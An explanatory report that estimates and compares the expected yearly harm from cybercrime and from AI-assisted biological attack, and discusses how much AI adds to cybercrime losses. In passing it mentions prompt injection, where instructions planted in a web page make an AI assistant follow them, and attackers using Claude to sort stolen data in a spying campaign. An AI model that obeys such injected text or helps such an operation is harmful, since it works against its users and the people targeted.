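# Cybercrime losses and the risk of AI-assisted biological attack: comparing the expected harm

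## What does it mean to compare the expected harm of cybercrime and biological attack?

Cybercrime includes cyber-dependent crime, such as ransomware, which targets computers, networks or data. It also includes cyber-assisted crime, which is ordinary crime, mainly fraud, committed with digital tools. Both happen every day and cost money. The most serious kind of biological attack is the deliberate release of a pathogen that starts an epidemic. Terrorists have not yet carried one out, but a single attack of this kind could kill millions of people.

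An AI system that writes good software can also help write malware, and one that can coach a student through laboratory work could also coach someone who intends harm. Developers generally refuse dangerous biology help more broadly than hacking help. One practical reason is that people who defend networks need to understand attacks, so a model that wouldn't discuss hacking at all would be useless to them. But refusals also hinder biologists, so this reason alone doesn't justify the difference.

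Expected harm is one test of whether the difference makes sense. It measures frequent, modest losses and a rare disaster in the same unit, so that they can be compared. Which is larger is not obvious in advance. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models epidemic attacks by lone actors and estimates thousands of expected deaths a year, even without help from advanced AI.

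### Expected harm

The expected harm of a threat is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. In symbols, if outcome *i* has probability *p*ᵢ in a given year and does harm *h*ᵢ, the expected harm for that year is

*E* = *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + *p*₃*h*₃ + …

Suppose one threat costs exactly $1 billion every year. Another causes no loss in most years, but has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. The second threat's expected annual harm is 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion, the same as the first. Someone who cares only about expected harm should pay the same amount to remove either threat.

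Cybercrime causes losses every year, whereas an epidemic attack with a 0.1% chance of happening each year has about a 90% chance of not happening even once in a century (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). The absence of past attacks is therefore very weak evidence that the threat is small, and an analyst cannot estimate it by counting past losses. Researchers can estimate cybercrime losses by asking a representative sample of people and firms what they lost, but for an epidemic attack they have to break the event into steps, judge the probability of each and multiply. If one of those probabilities is ten times too high, the expected harm will be too, and there may be no data to check it against.

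Expected harm also does not depend on whether a loss comes all at once or in many small parts. A million frauds of $1,000 each count the same as one incident that costs $1 billion. Some people regard this as the whole merit of the measure. Others think a disaster that society cannot recover from deserves more weight than its expected harm gives it, so for them, equal expected harm would not show that two risks are equally serious.

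### Total harm, the AI increment and the preventable part

A threat's total yearly harm can be far larger than the harm AI causes, which can be far larger than the harm a safeguard would prevent. People who argue about AI misuse often quote the total as if it were one of the other two.

The total is all the harm the threat causes in a year. It includes a baseline, the yearly harm expected without the AI capability in question. Ransomware gangs and fraudsters made money long before language models existed, and most of their crime would continue even if models refused every malicious request.

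The AI increment is the harm that the AI capability adds to the baseline. Lukosiute and colleagues express it as the baseline multiplied by the uplift, which is the percentage rise in harm that AI causes. If a crime costs $200 billion a year and AI raises the damage by 5%, the increment is $10 billion a year. The increment can be negative, because defenders use AI as well, and Lukosiute and colleagues leave open the possibility that AI will reduce the harm from cybercrime overall.

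A safeguard prevents only some share of the increment. AI developers use several kinds of safeguards. They train models to refuse certain requests. They run classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller programs that screen what users type and what the model produces, and block dangerous exchanges. They also monitor accounts for patterns of misuse, ban offenders, and restrict access, for instance by offering the most capable version only to customers whose identity and purpose they have checked. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, most of this is voluntary in the United States, and screening orders for synthetic DNA, a safeguard outside the AI industry, is not mandatory across the whole private market.

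None of these measures works on a person who can get the same help elsewhere. A refusal from the newest model prevents almost no harm if a fraudster can write equally good messages with an older model that anyone can download. It may prevent a good deal of harm if only the newest model can supply the missing skill, though skilled users may also find ways around a refusal or a classifier. The amount of preventable harm therefore depends on how hard the capability is to find elsewhere and how well the safeguard works, as well as on how serious the crime is.

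With invented numbers, the ranking of two threats can change on the way down:

| | Frequent crime | Rare attack |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, per year | $200 billion | $1 billion |
| Effect of AI | 5% rise | tenfold rise |
| AI increment | $10 billion | $9 billion |
| Share a safeguard prevents | 20% | 60% |
| Harm prevented, per year | $2 billion | $5.4 billion |

The frequent crime's figure is 200 times the rare attack's in the top row of the table and less than half of it in the bottom row. Different numbers would give a different result. But a percentage rise is hard to interpret without the baseline, and a very large baseline does not by itself justify a strict safeguard.

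A developer or regulator should weigh the last row of such a table against the safeguard's drawbacks, which are turning away researchers, slowing down defenders and spending money on monitoring. Published estimates mostly stop a row or two earlier. Righetti deliberately calculates risk before any mitigation, because a decision-maker needs that baseline to judge how much a mitigation would help. His figure for added harm is therefore an upper limit on what safeguards against that threat could prevent, and they would actually prevent less. The distinction between total and added harm also matters for harm thresholds, the levels of deaths or damage at which some company policies and laws call for stronger measures, because a threat's total harm can pass a threshold even when its added harm falls well short.

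### Turning deaths into dollars

Cybercrime estimates are in dollars and epidemic estimates are in deaths. Analysts compare them using the value of a statistical life, which puts a dollar value on a small reduction in many people's risk of death.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains the value of a statistical life with a group of 100,000 people. Suppose each would pay $100 to reduce their own risk of dying that year by 1 in 100,000, which would mean one fewer death across the group. Together they would pay $10 million, which is the value of a statistical life for this group. It is not the price of a particular person's life, because nobody knows whose death the money would avert.

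*Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, from the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly rich countries), describes two ways economists estimate such figures. They survey people about what they would pay for a little more safety, or they infer the value from people's choices, such as accepting a dangerous job for extra wages. Governments then multiply the value by the number of deaths a policy is expected to prevent. Although the method can seem callous, the OECD argues that any policy that trades money against safety puts a value on life anyway, and that leaving the value unstated makes it vary from one decision to the next.

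The dollar value of a life depends heavily on whose willingness to pay one uses. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, a chapter of the same review, gives mean values of $8.5 million for the United States, $7.1 million for OECD members and $2.7 million for the world as a whole, in 2022 dollars. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now yields $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. Righetti uses about $8.75 million. So 1,000 expected deaths a year convert to $2.7 billion at the OECD's global value, $8.75 billion at Righetti's and $14.2 billion at the Department of Transportation's, a fivefold spread that comes from the choice of value alone.

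Most of the gap between the global and American figures comes from differences in income. People with less money can pay less for safety, and the OECD's default advice is to scale the value to each country's income. This is fairly uncontroversial for a national road scheme, but for an epidemic that crosses borders it means that a death in a poor country adds less to the total than a death in a rich one, which a reader may reasonably reject. The OECD accepts that a single value across countries can be justified in some cases. Cybercrime totals also give more weight to wealthy victims, because they have more to lose and a dollar counts the same whoever loses it.

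There is also some doubt about using the method for catastrophes, because it is based on what people would pay for small changes in individual risk. Expected deaths can be expressed that way, since 8,000 expected deaths a year among eight billion people is an annual risk of one in a million for each person. The OECD also finds that the type of risk makes little difference to the value, with cancer as a possible exception. But using the method for catastrophes still assumes that what people say they would pay for cleaner air is a guide to what they would pay to prevent millions of deaths at once.

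Both dollar figures are incomplete, and they omit different kinds of harm. The value of a statistical life does not cover non-fatal illness, which the OECD recommends valuing separately, and Righetti's headline figures count only deaths. Lukosiute and colleagues leave out lost intellectual property, damaged reputations and the distress of fraud victims.

### 90% intervals

Nobody knows these quantities exactly, so careful estimators give a range. A 90% interval is a range that the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. If someone puts the yearly cost of a crime at $10 billion to $90 billion with 90% confidence, they usually mean there is a 5% chance that it is below $10 billion and a 5% chance that it is above $90 billion. If an estimator with good judgement gives a hundred such intervals, about ninety of them should contain the true value.

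Righetti's intervals describe uncertainty about the expected harm, not about the number of deaths in a particular year, which for this kind of attack will almost always be zero. For rare disasters, these two ranges can be very different. In the earlier example of a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss, the expected harm is $1 billion, but a 90% interval for next year's actual loss runs from zero to zero because there is a 99.9% chance of no loss.

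He gets them by simulation. Each of his inputs, such as the number of people with the relevant skills or the share who would want to attack, has its own range. The simulation draws a value for every input, multiplies them, and repeats this 100,000 times. The interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results. Multiplying uncertain inputs widens the interval quickly. If three independent inputs each have a 90% interval that reaches a factor of ten in each direction, and their errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the 90% interval for the product reaches a factor of about 54 in each direction. This is partly why estimates of biological risk are wide, and more careful arithmetic would not narrow them. Cybercrime intervals are narrower, but Lukosiute and colleagues conclude they are still too wide for an increase due to AI to show up in the aggregate figures.

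### Mean and median

Suppose ten people fall for a scam. Nine lose $100 and one loses $10,000. The median loss, the middle value when the losses are listed in order, is $100. The mean, which is the total divided by ten, is $1,090. The median describes a typical victim's loss well, but the total is the number of victims multiplied by the mean, or $10,900. Multiplying by the median instead gives $1,000, which is too low by a factor of more than ten.

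A distribution like this, with many small values and a few very large ones, is called right-skewed. Cybercrime losses have this shape. Lukosiute and colleagues chose a British government survey as their main source on business losses partly because it reported means.

It is easy to make the same mistake when a probability is uncertain. Suppose three estimates of the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster seem equally credible: 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The median is 1 in 1,000, which gives $1 billion a year. The mean is 0.37%, which gives $3.7 billion. Expected harm is a mean, so the correct figure is $3.7 billion, and nearly all of it comes from the most pessimistic estimate. If a critic rejects that estimate as absurd, the figure falls to about half a billion dollars. Much of the disagreement over a skewed distribution like this one is therefore about its extreme end, which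 nobody can observe.

Righetti labels his central results for biological attacks as expected deaths, but they appear to be the medians of his simulations. The mean would be higher because his distribution is so skewed. How much higher depends largely on tail risk, the part of expected harm that comes from rare, extreme outcomes. When he compares sources on how many people an epidemic attack might kill, leaving out the very largest epidemics cuts the average by more than half.

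## How much do cybercrime and ransomware cost the world each year?

Published estimates of the yearly cost of cybercrime range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions, mostly because they count different things. Some include online fraud as well as hacking, and some add repairs, security budgets and lost sales to the money criminals take. A few measure what attackers could in theory destroy rather than actual losses. Lukosiute and colleagues' estimate of $500 billion a year is the best-founded global total, but it depends on several guesses, and a different reading of one of their tables would raise it by more than $200 billion.

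### Why the estimates differ

The annual cost of each type of cybercrime is the number of potential victims multiplied by the share who become victims in a year and by the average cost per victim. The total is the sum across all types. Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates and found problems with every part of this calculation except the number of potential victims, which a census or business register can usually supply.

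Estimates of cybercrime losses depend heavily on which crimes an analyst includes. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), victims reported $20.877 billion of losses in 2025, and fraud made up 85% of it. The categories closest to pure hacking (ransomware, other malware, corporate data breaches, hijacked networks of computers and hijacked phone numbers) came to about $518 million, or 2.5%. Lukosiute and colleagues include fraud, partly because criminals commit a good deal of it with personal data that hackers have stolen.

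The direct costs of cybercrime are the money that criminals get through theft, deception or ransom. Response costs are what victims spend afterwards on consultants, lawyers and new equipment, and defence costs are spending on prevention. Indirect costs include lost sales, damaged reputation and stolen trade secrets. Lukosiute and colleagues leave out indirect costs because estimating them takes so much guesswork. For example, a company may discover that someone copied its designs but never learn who used them or how much business it lost.

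The data on victims are poor too. Most victims never report the crime, so totals based on complaints are too low. Databases of known incidents overstate the typical loss, because an attack usually has to be expensive to be included. Surveys can also overstate victims' losses, because a bank or an insurer may later repay some of the money.

Security companies also have a reason to prefer large numbers, because frightening figures bring publicity to firms that sell protection. This doesn't prove that any particular vendor's estimate is wrong, but it is a good reason to distrust one that comes without an explanation. Lukosiute and colleagues had to build 20 of their 27 estimates themselves from surveys, complaints and other data. Of the seven they took from elsewhere, three are from RAND, an American policy research institute, and four are from companies that publish no method.

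### The trillion-dollar figures

The best-known figure is $10.5 trillion for 2025, from the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures. *Will The Cybercrime Economy Plateau In 2026?* (2026), an article in the firm's own Cybercrime Magazine, quotes the firm's founder, Steve Morgan, on what the figure includes: stolen money, destroyed data, lost productivity, stolen intellectual property, embezzlement, fraud, disruption to business, investigation and repair, reputational harm, legal costs, possibly fines, "plus other factors". The list covers nearly every kind of cost anyone has proposed, but Morgan gives no amount for any item, no number of victims and no average loss.

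The firm's published growth rates are not very consistent. It expects growth of 2.5% a year, which would take the total to $12.2 trillion in 2031. Morgan rejects another widely quoted figure, $23 trillion by 2027, and blames it on people who kept adding 15% a year to his predictions. But adding 15% a year to the $10.5 trillion for 2025 gives $13.9 trillion in 2027, and the total would not pass $23 trillion until 2031. The magazine also gives $1 trillion as the firm's estimate for 2020. Reaching $10.5 trillion five years later would take growth of 60% a year.

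The $10.5 trillion figure is also hard to believe. It is about a tenth of world output, or some $1,300 per person. The world spends roughly $200 billion a year on cybersecurity, so if the figure were right, firms and governments would be tolerating losses about fifty times as large as their security budgets. They may well underinvest, but probably not by that much. Because there is no method to examine, the figure shouldn't be used as a baseline.

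In 2018 Paul Dreyer and colleagues at RAND used a published method to build three models, which gave total costs of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. They designed the models to estimate how much value is exposed to cyber attack, rather than how much cybercrime costs each year.

RAND's first two models estimate what share of each industry's assets and income is open to attack, multiply it by the share an attack would destroy, and add the knock-on effects on other industries. As Lukosiute and colleagues point out, neither model includes the probability that an attack happens. The results are therefore like an estimate of fire losses that assumes every house in a town burns. If the town has 1,000 houses worth $300,000 each, and a fire typically destroys half of a house's value, that estimate would be $150 million. If only one house burns each year, the town loses $150,000 a year.

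The smallest figure takes its share of assets at risk from a Deloitte study of about 50 Dutch companies. The $10.1 trillion model uses financial data from 4,447 listed companies and treats everything they own as exposed; RAND gives a cornfield as an example. The $22.5 trillion model starts from about 900 recorded incidents, calculates the fraction of revenue each victim lost, and applies those fractions to whole industries, as if every company had been hit as badly as those in the database. The result is about 22% of world output. Lukosiute and colleagues have very low confidence in all three figures as measures of actual losses, although they accept that RAND never meant them to be used that way.

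### Scaling up complaints to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes reports from people and businesses, mostly in the United States. It received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025. Total reported losses rose 26% from 2024 and were roughly five times the $4.2 billion reported in 2020. Investment fraud accounted for $8.6 billion of the 2025 losses, business email compromise for $3 billion, and fake technical support for $2.1 billion. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a supplier or colleague and redirects a payment.

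The $20.9 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2025 does not measure the total cost of cybercrime in the United States, let alone the world. CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) notes that an unknown number of victims never report. The FBI also records mainly money that victims paid or had stolen, and some of that money is recovered. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team froze $679 million, which was 58% of the $1.16 billion at stake in the cases it took on but only about 3% of all reported losses.

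Lukosiute and colleagues scaled the 2024 total, $16.6 billion, up to the world and then corrected for under-reporting. World output is about 3.8 times American output, so if losses are proportional to output, the worldwide equivalent is about $63 billion. A former head of IC3 said that only 10% to 12% of American victims reported in 2016, and British estimates are similar. If victims report about 10% of losses, the worldwide total is about $630 billion, and if they report about 90%, it is $70 billion. The same calculation with the 2025 figure gives $88 billion to $793 billion.

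The high end assumes that people who don't report lose as much on average as people who do. That seems unlikely, because someone who has lost $200,000 has much more reason to contact the FBI than someone who has lost $50. If 10% of victims report but account for half of all losses, the right correction is to double the reported total, not multiply it by ten.

This can be roughly checked for one large crime, cryptocurrency investment fraud. Victims reported $7.2 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, and the FBI attributes these scams largely to organised groups in Southeast Asia. Multiplying by 3.8 gives $27 billion worldwide. If the FBI had heard about only a tenth of the money, the worldwide loss would be about $270 billion. But the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimates that the region's online fraud networks take in $27.4 billion to $36.5 billion a year. Lukosiute and colleagues,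 who cite this figure, think scam workers worldwide earn more, between $35 billion and $111 billion, but even that is far below $270 billion.

This check is not conclusive. The UN explains little of its method, its figure is from an earlier year, and scammers may target Americans out of proportion to the size of the US economy. Still, it suggests that the tenfold correction is much too large for this crime, and that the upper end of the range is too high.

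### Building an estimate from surveys

Victimisation surveys, which ask a representative sample about their losses, largely avoid the reporting problem. Lukosiute and colleagues use one survey of businesses and another of individuals, then add spending on cyber defence.

**Businesses.** The British government's 2025 survey covered 2,180 businesses. Lukosiute and colleagues turn its results into a world total as follows.

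| Step | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses with a breach or attack in the past year | 43% | Survey |
| Share of those with a harmful outcome, such as stolen money or lost files | 16% | Survey |
| Average cost of the worst incident in that group | £8,260 | Survey |
| Average cost per business, in dollars | $726 | Product of the rows above |
| From the worst incident to all incidents in the year | × 3 | Judgement |
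| British businesses with employees | 1.43 million | Official statistics |
| Adding the public sector | × 1.8 | Government spending as a share of output |
| From Britain to the world | × 32 | Ratio of outputs |

Multiplying this out gives about $179 billion, or $164 billion with the rounder inputs that Lukosiute and colleagues list beside their answer. They round to $200 billion and treat about $125 billion of that as response costs. The rounding is generous, but it matters far less than the uncertainty in the inputs.

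The weakest step is multiplying by three. The survey asks only about the cost of the worst incident, but the average affected business has around 20 a year. If only the worst incident cost anything, the world total would be about $60 billion. If all 20 were equally bad, it would be about $1.2 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues expect a few bad incidents to account for most of the damage, so they choose a multiplier near the low end, which is reasonable but still a guess.

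The public-sector step probably overstates the total somewhat. Government spending in Britain is about 44% of output, but a large part of it is pensions and benefits, which go to households rather than to running offices and hospitals that hackers could attack. The total could also be too low, because the survey has cost data from fewer than 80 businesses with 250 or more employees and could easily miss the rare, enormous losses of the largest companies. The British government itself warns against extrapolating from the cost data.

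**Individuals.** In the other survey, Breen, Herley and Redmiles asked roughly 10,000 American adults in 2020 about six crimes. The expected loss per adult from each crime is the share of people who fell victim to it multiplied by the victims' average loss.

| Crime | Victims in a year | Average loss | Loss per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank or card fraud | 1.082% | $3,546 | $38.37 |
| Advance fee scams | 0.280% | $1,659 | $4.65 |
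| Goods that never arrived | 3.205% | $117 | $3.74 |
| Buyers who never paid | 0.344% | $419 | $1.44 |
| Extortion | 0.116% | $759 | $0.88 |
| Overpayment scams | 0.052% | $376 | $0.20 |
| Total | | | about $49 |

Bank and card fraud makes up 78% of the total, so most of the world estimate for individuals is based on what roughly 110 Americans (1.082% of 10,000) said they lost in 2020. Banks may since have refunded some of them.

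Lukosiute and colleagues then adjust for inflation (1.25), multiply by 267 million American adults and scale to the world (3.8). This comes to about $62 billion. But the survey asked about only six crimes, so they divide by the share of all cybercrime against individuals that those six represent, and at this point their table contradicts itself. It lists the share as 14%, while the formula underneath uses 30%:

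$62 billion ÷ 0.30 ≈ $207 billion

$62 billion ÷ 0.14 ≈ $444 billion

The table's result is $240 billion, which matches neither, and the final estimate rounds to $200 billion. The text does not resolve this, because it gives roughly 30% for both the original survey and the 2024 complaints in one place, but describes a fall from 30% in 2019 to 14% in 2024 in another.

Part of the confusion may arise because the share can refer to complaints or to money. In the FBI's 2025 data, the categories that best match the six crimes made up about 17% of complaints but only about 5% of losses, because investment fraud causes such large losses. Lukosiute and colleagues weight by number of incidents, as Breen and colleagues did, but acknowledge that weighting by dollars may be more correct.

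Dividing $62 billion by 5%, the share of money, gives more than $1 trillion, which is not believable either. A share of money is the natural choice for scaling up a sum of money, but this one comes from a survey whose mix of crimes is very different from that in the FBI's data. Card fraud makes up most of the losses in the survey but only about a quarter of the losses from the same six crimes in the FBI's data, presumably because people whose cards are misused call their bank and not the FBI.

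About $62 billion of the estimate for individuals therefore comes from survey answers, and the rest is an allowance for crimes the survey did not cover. The allowance should be large, because reported investment fraud alone nearly doubled between 2023 and 2025. If 14% is right, the total for all cybercrime rises from about $500 billion to about $740 billion.

**Defence.** Three market research firms put worldwide spending on cybersecurity in 2024 at $155 billion, $193 billion and $244 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues use $200 billion as a middle value. Some of this pays for cleaning up after attacks, which the business estimate already includes, so they assume that half is defence and count $100 billion, though they have no data on the split. The spending figures measure security companies' revenue, so they leave out the wages of firms' own security staff.

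Adding the three parts gives $500 billion, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues show no calculation for the interval, saying only that they remain highly uncertain about the true value. Elsewhere they give a range of $200 billion to $550 billion, which looks too narrow given how much the total depends on multiplying by three and on whether 14% or 30% is used. The wider interval contains both versions of the estimate for individuals, and its upper end is about a tenth of the $10.5 trillion figure.

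### An older check

In 2012, Ross Anderson and colleagues published *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, a survey that the British Ministry of Defence had requested because of concerns that existing estimates were exaggerated. It gave figures for each crime and separated direct, indirect and defence costs. Anderson and colleagues refused to add the figures up because they expected people to quote the total without the caveats. In one of their examples, a network of hijacked computers that sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners around $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on blocking spam.

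The 2019 follow-up, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, found a similar pattern. Payment fraud and similar crimes cost a typical citizen tens of dollars a year, as did defence against cybercrime. Newer computer crimes cost tens of cents. Tax and welfare fraud, which people now commit online, cost the low hundreds of dollars, but Lukosiute and colleagues don't try to measure these frauds.

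Parts of the newer estimate agree with "tens of dollars". The figure taken directly from the survey is $49 per American adult, and the American share of the $100 billion defence figure, in proportion to output, is just under $100 per adult. The allowance for other crimes raises individual losses to about $200 per adult, or $440 with the 14% share. Some of that increase must be real, because investment fraud has grown so much since 2019.

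The business figure also comes to about $200 per American adult, which is harder to reconcile with the cents that Anderson and colleagues attribute to newer computer crimes. The categories don't match exactly, since the business survey includes ordinary fraud against companies and the cost of cleaning up after it. Even so, the business half of the estimate has less independent support than the individual half, so if the true total is well below $500 billion, the error is more likely to be in the business half.

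### What ransomware costs

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many gangs also steal the data and threaten to publish it. Ransomware gets far more attention than most frauds, but the FBI recorded only $32.3 million of ransomware losses in 2025, about 0.15% of all losses reported to it.

That number is far too low, as the FBI explains. It normally excludes lost business, time, wages, files and equipment, and the cost of hiring outside specialists. Some victims report an attack without estimating their losses, and the total also leaves out attacks that victims report to local FBI offices. The average loss across the 3,611 complaints is about $9,000, less than one specialist firm might charge for the cleanup.

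Other sources measure ransom payments more directly. Ransomware gangs usually demand cryptocurrency, which moves on a public ledger, and the analysis company Chainalysis adds up the payments that reach addresses it has linked to gangs. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) puts the total at $820 million for 2025. The company expects this to approach or exceed $900 million as it identifies more addresses, just as its total for 2024 grew from $813 million to $892 million. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, adds up the payments that banks report to it. Its totals appear in the Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026). The FBI's earlier figures come from its *2023 Internet Crime Report* (2024) and, for 2024, from SC Media (2026).

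| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Payments reported by banks | Payments traced by Chainalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $59.6 million | $1.1 billion | – |
| 2024 | $12 million | $734 million | $892 million |
| 2025 | $32.3 million | – | $820 million so far |

The FBI does not capture a steady fraction of ransomware payments, so an analyst can't estimate the total by multiplying its figure by a constant. The bank total was about 18 times the FBI's in 2023 and about 60 times in 2024. Between 2024 and 2025 the FBI's figure nearly tripled while the Chainalysis total fell by 8%. The FBI's figure for 2020 was almost $30 million, close to where it is now, according to *FBI releases annual IC3 crime report* (2021). Whether a few large victims fill in the form could explain most of these jumps, so the FBI's figures are almost no help in judging whether ransomware is getting worse.

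Ransoms are also a poor guide to the damage, because the total paid can fall in a year when the damage rises. A company that refuses to pay still has to rebuild its systems, and it may be unable to work in the meantime. Chainalysis estimates that only about 28% of ransoms were paid in 2025, possibly the lowest share ever, while the number of victims the gangs claimed rose by 50%. Some of those claims are false or repeat old victims.

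A 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shows how large the difference can be. It stopped production lines in several countries, and Chainalysis, which calls it the costliest cyber event in British history, cites an estimate of £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) for the economic damage. That is three times all the ransom payments Chainalysis traced worldwide that year and nearly 80 times the FBI's ransomware total. Chainalysis covers the attack in its review of ransomware but mentions no ransom. If the company paid nothing, the attack would add nothing to a total of payments. The FBI's method would leave out most of the damage even if the victim had been American.

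The attack also exposes a weakness in the business survey. The survey calculation puts the yearly cost to all British businesses at about £2.4 billion, before the allowance for the public sector. This attack alone did nearly 80% as much damage. Much of that was lost production, which Lukosiute and colleagues mostly intend to exclude, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But a survey with cost data from fewer than 80 large companies will hardly ever include a victim like this one, so it will miss a large part of the total in a year when such an attack happens.

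Ransomware therefore caused at least several billion dollars of damage in 2025, if the Jaguar Land Rover attack counts as ransomware, and perhaps much more. The payment figures can't narrow this estimate, because nobody knows how much the thousands of other victims spent on recovery or lost in sales.

### Is stolen money a loss to society?

When a scammer takes $10,000 from a pensioner, the scammer gains what the pensioner loses. Economists call this a transfer, and in a strict account of society's resources it is not a loss. When a company spends $10,000 on rebuilding its computers after an attack, society loses the useful work the engineers could have done instead.

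The estimate by Lukosiute and colleagues includes both transfers and real uses of resources. Nearly all of the $200 billion that individuals lose is transfers. Of the $200 billion that businesses lose, about $125 billion is the cost of responding, so at most $75 billion is stolen money. Transfers therefore make up as much as $275 billion of the total. The remaining $225 billion or so is spent on response and defence, which is work and equipment that the world would not need if there were no cybercrime.

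Leaving out the transfers would understate the harm to society, though. The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that the prospect of stealing leads thieves to put effort into theft, and that society loses this effort as well as what it spends on locks and police. For example, the United Nations estimates that gangs may be holding around 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia and forcing them to run online scams. Their labour produces nothing of value, and the totals don't include their suffering.

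A stolen dollar does less good for the thief than it did for its owner. People aged 60 and over reported $7.7 billion of losses to the FBI in 2025, and many of them have little chance of earning the money back. An FBI operation that warned 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency fraud that year referred 38 of them for suicide intervention. Some of the money also pays for further harm. According to the FBI, North Korea sends workers to take remote IT jobs under false identities and uses the revenue to fund its weapons programme.

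Many people would also say that public policy should not count a thief's gain as a benefit that offsets the victim's loss, so the whole $10,000 should count as a loss. This is a moral judgement that economics can't settle. It seems right for deciding how hard to protect people from fraud. It is less obviously right for comparing cybercrime with an epidemic, because a thief ends up with the stolen money, while nobody gains the years of life that the dead have lost.

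An analyst who excludes transfers would start from about $225 billion a year instead of $500 billion, and add the resources criminals use up. The dispute over 14% or 30% would then hardly matter, because it affects only the money stolen from individuals.

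## How much does AI add to cybercrime losses?

AI's effect on cybercrime losses is very uncertain, and AI could even reduce them overall. Victims who complained to the FBI in 2025 linked AI to about 4% of the money they lost. Some of those frauds would have happened without AI, and many people never find out that a scammer used it, so the true effect could be well below or well above 4%. Models based on AI test results predict large increases for particular crimes, but they don't account for any response from defenders.

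### The formula and what goes into it

AI increment = baseline losses × percentage change due to AI

Lukosiute and colleagues start from a baseline of about $500 billion a year in cybercrime losses and calculate that a 0.2% rise would add $1 billion, a 2% rise $10 billion and a 20% rise $100 billion. They leave estimating the actual percentage to later research. The baseline is also uncertain, and any error in it changes the increment proportionally. At the ends of their 90% interval for the baseline, $100 billion and $1 trillion, a 2% rise would add $2 billion or $20 billion.

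AI can increase losses in three ways. It can create more victims, for example by letting the same number of criminals approach more people. It can raise the average loss by helping criminals find what is most valuable. Lukosiute and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on a spying campaign in which the attackers used Claude, the company's AI model, to search databases and sort the contents by intelligence value. It can also make new crimes possible, such as prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in a web page so that an AI assistant reading it follows them.

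Losses from a crime equal the number of victims times the average loss, so if AI raises both by 10%, losses go up by 21%. The increase also depends on how large those losses already are, so a dramatic new use of AI in a small crime can add less to total cybercrime losses than making ordinary fraud slightly more effective.

### Why total losses don't reveal the effect

The 90% interval for yearly losses is $900 billion wide, so even a 20% rise, which would add $100 billion, could easily go unnoticed.

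The wide interval makes it hard to tell whether losses have changed, because the errors in cybercrime data vary from year to year. The FBI's ransomware figure, for example, can jump in a year when traced ransom payments fall. Survey results also vary by chance. If researchers repeated the American survey behind the estimate for individuals and the true fraud rate had not changed, the count of about 110 bank and card fraud victims would still differ by 20% or more about one time in seven. The few very large losses that dominate the average would add more noise.

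Even a perfect count of losses would not explain why they had changed. Losses reported to the FBI rose 26% in 2025, but more people may have reported their losses, and criminal groups may have expanded for reasons unrelated to AI. To isolate AI's effect, an analyst would have to know what losses would have been without AI.

Lukosiute and colleagues suggest looking for more direct signs instead. Analysts could check malware samples for AI-written code, follow discussions of AI tools on criminal forums, track changes in how fraud operations use labour, and regularly test what AI models can do at each stage of typical attacks. They would do this for a representative set of crimes, weighted by the damage each causes. A standing panel of security practitioners, researchers and economists would then periodically judge whether AI had raised the damage from a crime by a substantial amount, such as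 20%.

This seems much better than watching the total, but most of these signs show only that criminals are using AI, so the panel would still have to guess how much more they steal as a result. Some signs are also hard to interpret. For example, gangs may need fewer of the people they force to run scams if AI replaces them, or want more if AI makes each one more productive. A change in their number could therefore mean that AI is helping scammers a great deal or hardly at all.

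### What victims told the FBI

The FBI's report for 2025 was its first with a section on AI. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, 22,364 complaints referred to AI, with losses of more than $893 million. That is 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all reported losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, which is about 7% of all investment scam losses. AI-related complaints accounted for about 2% of losses in all other categories combined.

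The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Much of the difference could come from the mix of crimes rather than from AI increasing what a scammer can steal. Investment scams, which tend to involve large losses, make up 71% of AI-related losses but only 41% of losses overall.

The FBI acknowledges that its AI figures may be too low. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a trade press article, calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is probably right for losses in which AI played some part, since victims usually can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote a message. But the figure is not a floor for losses that AI caused, because a scammer who wrote convincing messages by hand in 2022 and uses a chatbot now may steal as much as before. Some complaints could also mention AI only because it was the bait, as in a fake AI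 trading scheme.

To work out from the FBI's figure how much AI added to losses, we therefore need to know how often victims notice AI and how often the crime would have failed without it. We know neither. If victims notice every case and a quarter of the crimes would have failed without AI, AI raised reported losses by about 1.1%. If they notice one case in five and all of the crimes would have failed without AI, the rise is about 27%. The world loses roughly $400 billion to cybercrime each year, excluding spending on defences against it, so these percentages give about $4 billion and $110 billion. The fractions behind both estimates are invented, and American complaints may not represent the world, but the FBI's data don't rule out either result.

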